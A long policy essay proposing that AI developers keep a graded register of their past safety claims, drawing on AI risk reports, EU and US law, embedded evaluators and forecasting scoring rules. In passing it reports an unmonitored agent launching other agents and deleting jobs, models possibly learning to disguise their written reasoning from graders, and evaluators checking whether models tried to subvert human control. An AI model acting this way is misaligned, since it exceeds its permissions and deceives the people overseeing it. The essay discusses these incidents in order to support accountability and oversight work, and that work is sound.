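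Anthropic's August report contains several candidates besides the missing filters. Contractors had unauthorized access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks in the spring, and the company learned of it only from an outside tip. An employee's unmonitored agent started other agents on computers with very sensitive resources, and the company noticed because the agents deleted other people's jobs. Filters meant to keep certain misleading examples out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

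Anthropic already reports numbers for one of the indicators. The company relies partly on reading what its models write while they reason. If training rewards or penalizes that writing, models may learn to make it look harmless, so Anthropic tries to keep it out of the grading. It estimated that grading was still exposed to this reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.27% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had fixed almost all the causes, and then found more. Outsiders can compare these percentages across models and see that the company's earlier assurances were too confident.

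However, a count of near misses depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for them. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it looked again. A company that never searches its records can report none, which makes it look safer than a more careful company. Developers therefore need to publish how many records they searched and how well the search finds incidents planted as a test.

### Safety cases that change with new data

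A safety case can also become a document that nobody reads. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, but a review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They missed a serious fire hazard that had been in the aircraft for decades.

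"Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI" (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes updating safety cases as new data arrive, using a method adapted from self-driving cars. The developer attaches a measurable indicator to each claim and sets a limit for it in advance. Software compares new data with the limit. If the indicator exceeds it, the software identifies which parts of the argument depend on the claim so that people can revise them.

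Suppose a developer claims that serious misbehavior occurs in at most one in a million sessions, and monitoring finds eight cases in three million. If the claim were true and the cases were independent, the chance of finding at least eight would be only about 1%. The developer would have to reconsider the claim and everything that depends on it, without waiting for the next report. Under Anthropic's current reporting schedule, a false claim could go uncorrected for half a year after the data had contradicted it.

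This method works best for facts about safeguards and predictions about behavior. It is much less useful for Claim 7, because developers can attach indicators only to dangers they have thought of. They could still record every incident that fits none of their listed threats. The contractor platforms would then have counted against the February report, because Anthropic had left them out entirely.

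Frequent updates could also make grading harder if each new version replaces the old one. In Anthropic's February report, Claim 1 was about what to expect based on experience with earlier models and on training. In August, Claim 1 was about covert capabilities. To find out what happened to the original claim, a reader has to compare the two arguments line by line. If each claim kept a permanent label, the developer could record when it was made, what evidence later contradicted it and when it was withdrawn.

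## Laws, auditors and outside access that could force a check

A permanent record of safety claims would make grading possible, but developers have little reason to keep one unless somebody requires it. British law requires the OBR to report on its own errors. AI developers have no equivalent duty in the EU, California or New York, although laws there come fairly close.

### Forecast dates in the EU's code

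The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

That chapter of the code requires developers to make forecasts that somebody could grade. A developer divides each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

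Suppose a developer wrote in January that it had a 20% chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks by the end of the year, and it then reached that tier in September. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64, but nobody has to calculate it. In its next framework, the developer must estimate when it will reach the tier after that, but it can leave out the old estimate.

At least every 12 months, developers already have to assess whether their framework is still adequate and list any occasions on which they failed to follow it. The EU could make them grade their forecasts in the same review by requiring them to compare the dates they predicted with what happened.

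For each model, the code also requires a report explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. If the developer later has grounds to think something has seriously undermined the reasoning, it must update the report and log what it changed and why. A discovery like Anthropic's missing filters could trigger an update. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates are the closest the code comes to making developers revisit past statements, but a developer only has to correct its report, not measure how far off the original estimate was.

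The Commission's AI Office receives these documents unredacted, while the public may see only a summary. The office could start grading the dates without any change to the code. The code names four risks that every signatory must cover, so five developers would supply about 20 estimates a year. The estimates wouldn't be independent, because a burst of progress would make all the dates look too late. But a few years of them could show whether developers tend to predict dates that are too early or too late.

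Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. It cannot fine them for a forecast date that turned out wrong.

### Honesty rules in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

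The law reaches past statements through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns in about 13 minutes. (The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion.)

The ban doesn't apply to a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general would therefore have to ask what the developer knew at the time, not whether the risk turned out to be higher. A developer could rate risks too low 20 times in a row without breaking any rule, as long as each rating was honest and reasonable.

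This exception may even discourage developers from grading themselves. Suppose a developer checks those 20 ratings and finds that its method produces ratings that are too low. Its next low rating will be harder to defend as reasonable. A competitor that never checked doesn't have this problem. Legislators could remove the disadvantage by requiring every large developer to grade its past assessments. They could also bar prosecutors from using an honest published grade as their only evidence of a violation.

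New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, rather than California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. That office can issue rules, so it might be able to require an annual comparison of old risk assessments with later evidence without a new law.

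### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a developer's past statements only if they can see what happened inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

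The two companies have carried this out differently. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and its access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

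In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. The table compares two of these arrangements with the powers of US national bank examiners, whom Anthropic has cited as a model:

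| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | National bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | All of the bank's affairs, by law |
| Who pays | Donors; the company supplies access and computing | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing | Banks, through compulsory fees to the regulator |
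| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information | Examination reports are confidential |
| Power to block publication | None | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Examiners don't publish |
| Who controls access | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | The regulator |

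OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for grading. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If the developer said the model was safe for internal use, Transluce could find that this was wrong and be unable to tell the public.

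Apollo Research faces a further restriction. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

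Apollo's assignment nevertheless comes close to grading. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert human control and that models have not attempted to do so during internal use. The claim about internal use concerns past behavior, so a single recorded attempt could disprove it.

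METR has also used its access at Anthropic to test an older claim, the company's August statement about research acceleration. Its May review of the February risk report shows how an evaluator can preserve an old claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. It published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, so readers can still see what it had objected to after Anthropic changes the text.

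But neither company's published terms oblige an evaluator to return to old claims. The simplest change would be a clause that lets the evaluator pick, say, ten of the developer's statements from the previous year and publish a verdict on each. The developer would also have to keep the old models and test software. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face noted that repeating a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and that different software around a model can change how well it performs. A grader who can't rebuild the original setup won't know whether a different result means the original claim was wrong.

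### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can take back any authority it grants, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it.

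The point about authority is hard to dispute, because a bank can't make its examiners leave and they can question its staff under oath. In METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could withdraw partway through and redact any non-public information. They don't seem to have abused this, since METR reported no important redactions apart from those noted in the text. But an evaluator who can lose access has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

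Legal authority isn't enough either. In 2010 the regulator's examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The regulator's own review later found that they had failed to follow up properly, and the scandal over accounts that customers had never requested broke in 2016. Because examination reports are confidential, no outsider could have noticed the lapse. METR can publish its conclusions, a form of influence that examiners lack.

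AI developers could usefully copy a rule from bank supervision. Under international standards from 1996, large trading banks use models to estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Each bank compares this figure with its actual results over 250 trading days. If the model is correct, losses should exceed the figure two or three times. At five such misses, supervisors can require the bank to hold more capital. At ten, they presume that the model is faulty, because a correct one would produce that many misses only about 0.03% of the time. Supervisors don't have to prove that anyone was dishonest, whereas California's law would reach an AI developer with an equally bad record only if its statements had been unreasonable or made in bad faith.

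### Who pays the evaluator

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and computing. It relies on donations, which protects it from commercial pressure, but there may not be enough donors to fund continuous evaluation of every large developer.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators.

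Good experimental evidence supports changing who pays auditors. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. But the result suggests that AI companies shouldn't both choose and pay the people who grade them.

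### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. They also agreed to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor deadline, so the companies may have to hire auditors before knowing what those auditors must check.

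The Accord is voluntary, and little is known about the auditors' duties. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", which could cover anything from an accounting firm's checklist to METR's investigations. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping the pledge. The published commitments don't require auditors to look at earlier risk ratings.

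Like the National Audit Office's review of the Treasury's referendum analysis, an audit of internal controls could approve every procedure behind a risk report without checking whether the rating was right.

Financial auditing has a better precedent. US auditing standards require auditors to review the significant estimates in the previous year's accounts for signs of bias. If a bank expected to lose $100 million on bad loans, but they eventually cost it $140 million, the auditor has to consider whether managers are habitually optimistic. The auditor doesn't have to conclude that the original estimate was unreasonable, since the managers could not have known everything that happened later. The January standards could include the same duty for risk ratings and capability thresholds.

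### What a stock-market filing changes

Anthropic's declaration that it had met its research threshold appeared in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If such a document contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. US regulators can also act.

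Since 1995, US law has protected companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, for example when clear warnings accompany them. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company has less protection in its first filing than it will have later, although courts may still dismiss a claim about a forecast that came with specific warnings. The weaker protection encourages companies to forecast carefully, but it can also encourage them to publish fewer forecasts.

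Opinions are harder to challenge. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that investors would reasonably expect to be told. Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our models have not reached the threshold," while its own staff estimate a 45% chance that they have. The belief may be sincere, but an investor could argue that the company should have disclosed the estimate.

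Companies can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that reported no material change in its risks, even though staff had already discovered that a bug in the Google+ social network exposed users' data. A developer that warns it "may" cross a threshold should therefore check that it hasn't already done so.

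All of this makes past statements legally relevant, but only an investor or regulator who suspects a problem will compare them with what happened. Securities law also protects investors, who may gain from a risk that falls on everybody else. If news of faster research raises the share price, few shareholders will complain that the company underestimated how fast the research would go.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, already suggests that managers consider disclosing how accurate their earlier financial projections were and presenting new ones in a format that makes later comparison easier. The commission could make both practices mandatory and extend them to AI developers' statements about capability thresholds.

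### Anthropic's own rules

A developer can also bind itself through its own policy, and Anthropic has done this more than most. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's members hold no shares in the company and help choose its board, and Anthropic must brief them regularly.

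This solves part of the problem with the Bank of England's commissioned reviews, because the managers who wrote a report no longer decide alone whether anyone reviews it. The trust could ask a reviewer to grade the previous report before reading the new one. But the policy doesn't require this, and Anthropic can amend the policy.

The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. In April it reported that it had achieved two of them, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

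The company did what it had promised, which is useful to know. But both goals were tasks under its control, and it could finish them without making anyone safer. A goal to find 90% of the test incidents that an outsider plants in the company's records would be easier to grade on results.

Anthropic had reviewed its own compliance once before, in October 2024. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to give the safety margin its policy required. The company judged that these problems had created minimal risk at most. It also concluded that the policy should be more flexible, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

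Anthropic set the rule, judged the breach and then relaxed the rule itself. The longer interval was defensible, since rushed tests can miss what a model can do, but an outside reviewer might have asked for better tests on the old schedule. The review also covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about its models were right.

### Investigations and subpoenas

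An investigator with a subpoena can get documents that a company would not give an evaluator. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

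The FTC, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product when it makes the claim. It can therefore ask for the tests behind an old assurance that a model was safe, and a company without such tests may face enforcement action even if nothing went wrong.

Congress can issue subpoenas too. A company can decline to answer a letter like Representative Casar's, but a committee can use a subpoena to require an answer. In September, members of the House science committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face at a briefing on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

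Investigations usually follow a failure, so they can show that a developer made a bad mistake, but not whether its ratings are usually too low.

A settlement can require checks that continue long after the investigation ends. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, it also imposed a 20-year order requiring an outside assessor to review the company's privacy program every two years. A similar order would apply only to the AI developer that settled, but it could require that developer to compare its past safety statements with later evidence on a fixed schedule, even without another incident.

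### Do company secrets prevent grading?

Developers' strongest objection to these checks is that the evidence contains secrets. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help people with bad intentions, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. Its answer is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

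The objection is about safety as well as money. If a report explained how Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy the method, and everyone would have less time to prepare for more dangerous models. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and say whether they affected its conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

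But METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Seeing the evidence helps readers most when the experts who have seen it are uncertain, because readers then can't just rely on the experts' conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much as possible. Competitors could learn one another's safety methods, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. The debate could include scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less than employees from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face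 described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

Cotra also doubts that checking companies' claims should come first. She thinks their current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and would rather have evaluators investigate the underlying questions as scientists do. She is right that grading a claim that the risk is "very low" would mean little. However, companies can keep making vague claims partly because nobody grades them. An evaluator could also investigate a model's behavior freely while checking the claims that are precise enough, such as a claim that a filter was running.

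Grading also requires much less disclosure than a full scientific report. Suppose a developer privately gives an evaluator 40 forecasts of test scores for models it hasn't released, each with a 90% range. A year later the evaluator publishes only that 27 of the scores fell inside their ranges, when about 36 should have. Readers would learn that the developer's ranges were too narrow, without competitors learning anything about how it trains its models.

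Secrets also lose value with time, so a publication delay like the Federal Reserve's could work for AI developers, whose training methods probably go out of date in less than five years. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their safety documents for five years and to describe, as far as they safely can, what they removed and why. The state could require them to publish the unredacted versions after two years, except for passages they can show are still dangerous or commercially valuable. Someone other than the developer would have to decide on those exceptions.

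## What a required self-evaluation would contain

A law that made AI developers grade their past statements would also have to specify what they must publish. No developer publishes such an evaluation now. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year, but its policy limits that review to whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Most parts of a self-evaluation already exist elsewhere, and a legislator or a willing developer could combine them.

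The core would be a yearly register of earlier claims. Each entry would give the original wording, what happened, a verdict, the cause of any error and what the developer changed as a result. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has kept a simple register of its own forecasts since 2018. It never edits a forecast after publication, and it gives a reason for every verdict. Of 69 graded forecasts, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right ("partials") and 23 as misses, an accuracy of 57% with half credit for partials and 48% without it. But the report grades its own work, and it advises readers to be suspicious of the partials, which made up half of the latest batch.

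The Office for Budget Responsibility is more thorough about causes and changes. It separates the effects of policy, shocks and modelling, and identifies "genuine errors", which it would have corrected before publication if it had spotted them. It also names the data release it counts as the outturn, and publishes databases on the development of its models. An AI developer could use similar categories for its own errors, such as an attack nobody knew about, a test that measured the wrong thing, or a filter somebody had switched off.

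### Choosing and recording the claims

The developer shouldn't decide alone which claims go into the register. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how much forecasters can improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Even a forecaster who knows that an event has probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should therefore skip every question where q is between 10% and 90%, because answering would probably make the average worse. A developer that picks its own claims has the same reason to leave out the uncertain ones.

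An outside body, such as a government institute or an evaluator that the developer doesn't pay, could pick half of the claims to be evaluated from the developer's published documents and let the developer nominate the rest. Anthropic's safety roadmap contains a claim that an outside body would probably pick but a developer might not. As of May 2026, Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its listed goals by the time its models could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It declared its research threshold met in November 2026, before the target dates of four of the seven goals. It is still unclear whether the expectation held, because Anthropic may have finished some goals early and it based the declaration on expected progress.

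The developer should file its forecasts with the outside body before anyone knows the outcome. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future.

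*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on how AI models behave in conversation, is an example. The researchers made 11 forecasts about models due for release within months. One was that Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 6.8 and 8.2 on holding back from giving advice, and they specified that a score above 8.5 or below 6.5 would prove the forecast wrong. Their reasoning relied on the previous model having got worse, but corrected data showed that it had improved. They left the forecast unchanged and disclosed the problem. They also admit that they registered the forecasts only internally, so readers have to trust their account of the dates.

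Registration doesn't help much if people can later change what they promised to measure. Many countries require medical researchers to register a trial's outcomes in advance. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies in 58. Researchers had added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. *COMPare* counted declared changes as correct, so the discrepancies weren't just legitimate changes of plan. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites an earlier study in which the published main outcomes differed from the registered ones in 46 of 147 adequately registered trials.

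The register should therefore freeze each definition until the claim is due. If a developer has a good reason to change a threshold, as Anthropic arguably did for biological weapons, it should report its findings under both the old and new wording for at least a year. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, so outsiders can find the old wording.

Most entries wouldn't need a probability, because a claim such as "the filters cover all outside traffic" is either true or false. The developer would give probabilities for perhaps ten events every six months. Anthropic came close to accepting the need for these forecasts in 2024, when it admitted that it couldn't confidently predict how much safety margin its tests left and wrote that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

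Publishing some definitions would help attackers, so the public version would omit them and the outside body would hold a sealed full version. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give sensitive test details to an independent third party and include a statement from that party in their public reports. A sealed copy also prevents the developer from quietly changing an unpublished definition.

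The developer could see the verdicts shortly before publication. The Treasury gets the OBR's final report two working days early, which leaves time to prepare a reply but hardly any to bargain over the text.

### A complete entry

Suppose a developer lodges a claim on January 4: "20% chance that an outside test finds a safeguard failure of type X within six months". The sealed version defines X as a single way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters on at least half of 50 dangerous questions. It also fixes the number of testers and their hours, because a developer could otherwise make a failure less likely by giving them less time. The finished entry might look like this:

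| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "20% chance that an outside test finds a safeguard failure of type X within six months" |
| Deadline | July 4 |
| Outturn | Testers found a failure on May 12 |
| Score | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| Verdict | The event happened, but one result can't show that 20% was too low |
| Cause | The developer had tested the filters mainly in English, and the testers switched between languages |
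| Change | Retrained the filters in 30 languages, and raised the next forecast to 35% because other gaps may remain |
| Decision affected | The February release, which managers would have delayed if the forecast had been above 40% |

A single bad score is weak evidence of a bad forecast. If a developer gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the developer's Brier score is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50%. But if 20% was exactly right, the developer would still get 0.64 one time in five, and 0.04 the other four times. The event was only 2.5 times as likely to happen if a critic who said 50% was right.

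Suppose the developer makes twenty such claims about different safeguards, each time putting the chance of failure at 20%. We would expect about four failures if those estimates were accurate, but testers find nine.

| | One claim, one failure | Twenty claims, nine failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Expected score if 20% is right | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance of at least this many failures if 20% is right | 20% | 1% |

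The average score has improved, but the evidence against the developer is much stronger. The developer was almost certainly overconfident about its safeguards, and would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time.

Smaller errors would often go undetected. If the developer put the chance of failure at 20% but the true chance were 40%, twenty claims would produce eight or more failures only 58% of the time, compared with about 3% if the developer were right. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one new method of attack could defeat several safeguards. The outside body should therefore mark failures that share a cause, so that readers don't count them as separate evidence.

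### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper, so a developer gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes a failure has a 20% chance, it can expect a score of 0.16 by forecasting 20%, compared with 0.17 by forecasting 10% and 0.20 by forecasting zero. Raising the forecast slightly above 20% would improve the score after a failure by four times as much as it would worsen the score without one, but a failure is only a quarter as likely as no failure, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

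Other rules that look reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the result, the same developer could expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying zero, so it would do best to say zero.

Prizes can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to rewarding only the best score. Suppose a regulator promises fewer inspections to whichever of two developers better predicts whether a filter they both use will fail. One developer believes the chance of failure is 20% and expects its rival to say 10%. If it says 20%, it wins only if the filter fails. It has a better chance of winning if it says 5%, because it then wins if the filter holds, which it thinks is 80% likely.

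Real contestants do think this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed, non-random rule can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. A regulator could more simply offer no prize and publish each developer's score without a ranking.

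Averaging a forecaster's score over the time a question stays open can also encourage dishonesty. Sempere and Lawsen examined platforms that did this. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and can't happen later. If it happens, the question closes and the average covers only those two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year, and fifty weeks of easy 0% forecasts dilute the early error. Someone who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by starting at 74%. The claim about safeguard X could also close early if testers found a failure, so the register should score one fixed forecast per claim and record any revisions separately.

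Most work on scoring rules also assumes that forecasters can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. An AI developer often can. If testers try less hard to break a safeguard that the developer calls strong, forecasting a low chance of a break makes a break less likely. In Chan's model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. If it moves a fifth of the way, a developer that believes the probability is 20% before its forecast has any effect gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 10%.

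Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a fixed amount and penalize them if an audit finds that they misreported their beliefs. A developer could likewise pay its forecasting staff a salary with no bonus for good scores and let the outside body compare their published forecasts with their internal ones.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial alternative. It shows how to design rules that keep the best-scoring answer close to an honest one for yes-or-no events on which the forecaster has limited influence. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a good reason to keep the register's probability questions to yes or no.

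### How developers might respond

A developer that expects a grade may make its claims vaguer. The outside body can prevent this by writing the questions itself and asking the developer only for dates and probabilities. The body would need experts who understand the safeguards, and their questions might still miss what matters. For example, a filter could pass a test on 50 listed questions but fail on one that isn't listed.

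Developers may also publish less. US companies often forecast their own quarterly profits, and *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Feng and Koch, 2010) found that managers were less likely to do so after forecasts that proved too optimistic. But investors notice when a company stops. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found that the shares of 96 companies that publicly gave up these forecasts fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement.

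The pandemic temporarily removed that penalty, because so many companies withdrew their forecasts at once. *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) identified 180 companies that had forecast regularly but stopped in 2020. By the end of 2021, 70 of them still hadn't resumed, which made the rate of stopping more than three times the usual one. This suggests that some companies had been forecasting only to avoid the penalty.

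Regulators could discourage large AI developers from staying silent by giving each the same number of questions and listing the ones it refuses to answer. This would also pressure some developers that have good reasons for refusing. The 70 companies that stopped forecasting their profits and did not resume had been about as accurate as those that resumed, and their shares did unusually well afterward.

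A developer could also get a good score by making safe predictions, such as a 1% chance for each of twenty unlikely disasters. The State of AI Report avoids such forecasts because they "would score well and say nothing". The outside body should choose events whose outcomes are uncertain and ask a panel of independent forecasters the same questions. If the panel also says 1%, the developer has shown no special skill. The panel would cost money and would need some confidential information. The scored questions would also leave out the worst dangers because they are too rare, so readers might pay less attention to them.

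A developer that fears blame may exaggerate instead, since people are less likely to criticize it for a failure it predicted. If it says 60% when it believes 20%, its expected Brier score doubles from 0.16 to 0.32, and over time its 60% forecasts will come true only 20% of the time, but it may not care about the worse score. A regulator could discourage exaggeration by requiring extra precautions above a set threshold, such as 40%. But a developer that believes 45% would then have a reason to say 39%, so the outside body would have to watch for forecasts that cluster just below the threshold.

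Developers may also try to change definitions by arguing that an old test is out of date. They will sometimes be right, because a test that every model passes is no longer informative. Scoring both the old and new versions could double the cost of testing, so the outside body should be able to retire an old test once it stops distinguishing between models.

The outside body also needs to decide in advance how results will be combined, since the AI Futures Project got quite different totals by averaging the same predictions in different ways.

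### The case against

A well-calibrated developer can still make reckless decisions. If it correctly forecasts a 20% chance of a serious failure and releases the model anyway, its forecast will get a good score. The entry for safeguard X therefore includes the decision that depended on the forecast. If no decision depends on a claim, the outside body should replace that claim.

Stating probabilities as numbers can also improve a decision before the forecasts can be scored, because it exposes disagreements between managers that a word like "low" would hide. But the objection is partly right, because a developer or the public can't use a scoring rule to decide whether a 20% chance of failure is acceptable.

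The work would also take staff time. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. At seven hours each, forty claims would take one person 280 hours, or about seven weeks. Finding the causes of errors would take longer, and rerunning an old test requires the old model and computing power. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can afford this, but it may have only a few people who understand a particular safeguard, and explaining last year's failure would leave them less time to fix this year's filters. This is a good reason to cap the register at about forty claims and exempt small developers.

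Developers replace their models within months, so a yearly report will often grade claims about models that people no longer use. Still, the register measures the accuracy of the staff and methods behind a forecast, and these usually produce the next forecast too. Short-lived models also provide more results per year. The 11 forecasts in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* were due within about five months.

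If a developer retires a model before a claim about it is due, the register should list the claim as void. Readers should be suspicious if most of the voided claims looked likely to fail. When a developer adopts a new training method, its old record may also be a poor guide to its next forecasts, and collecting twenty new results could take a year.

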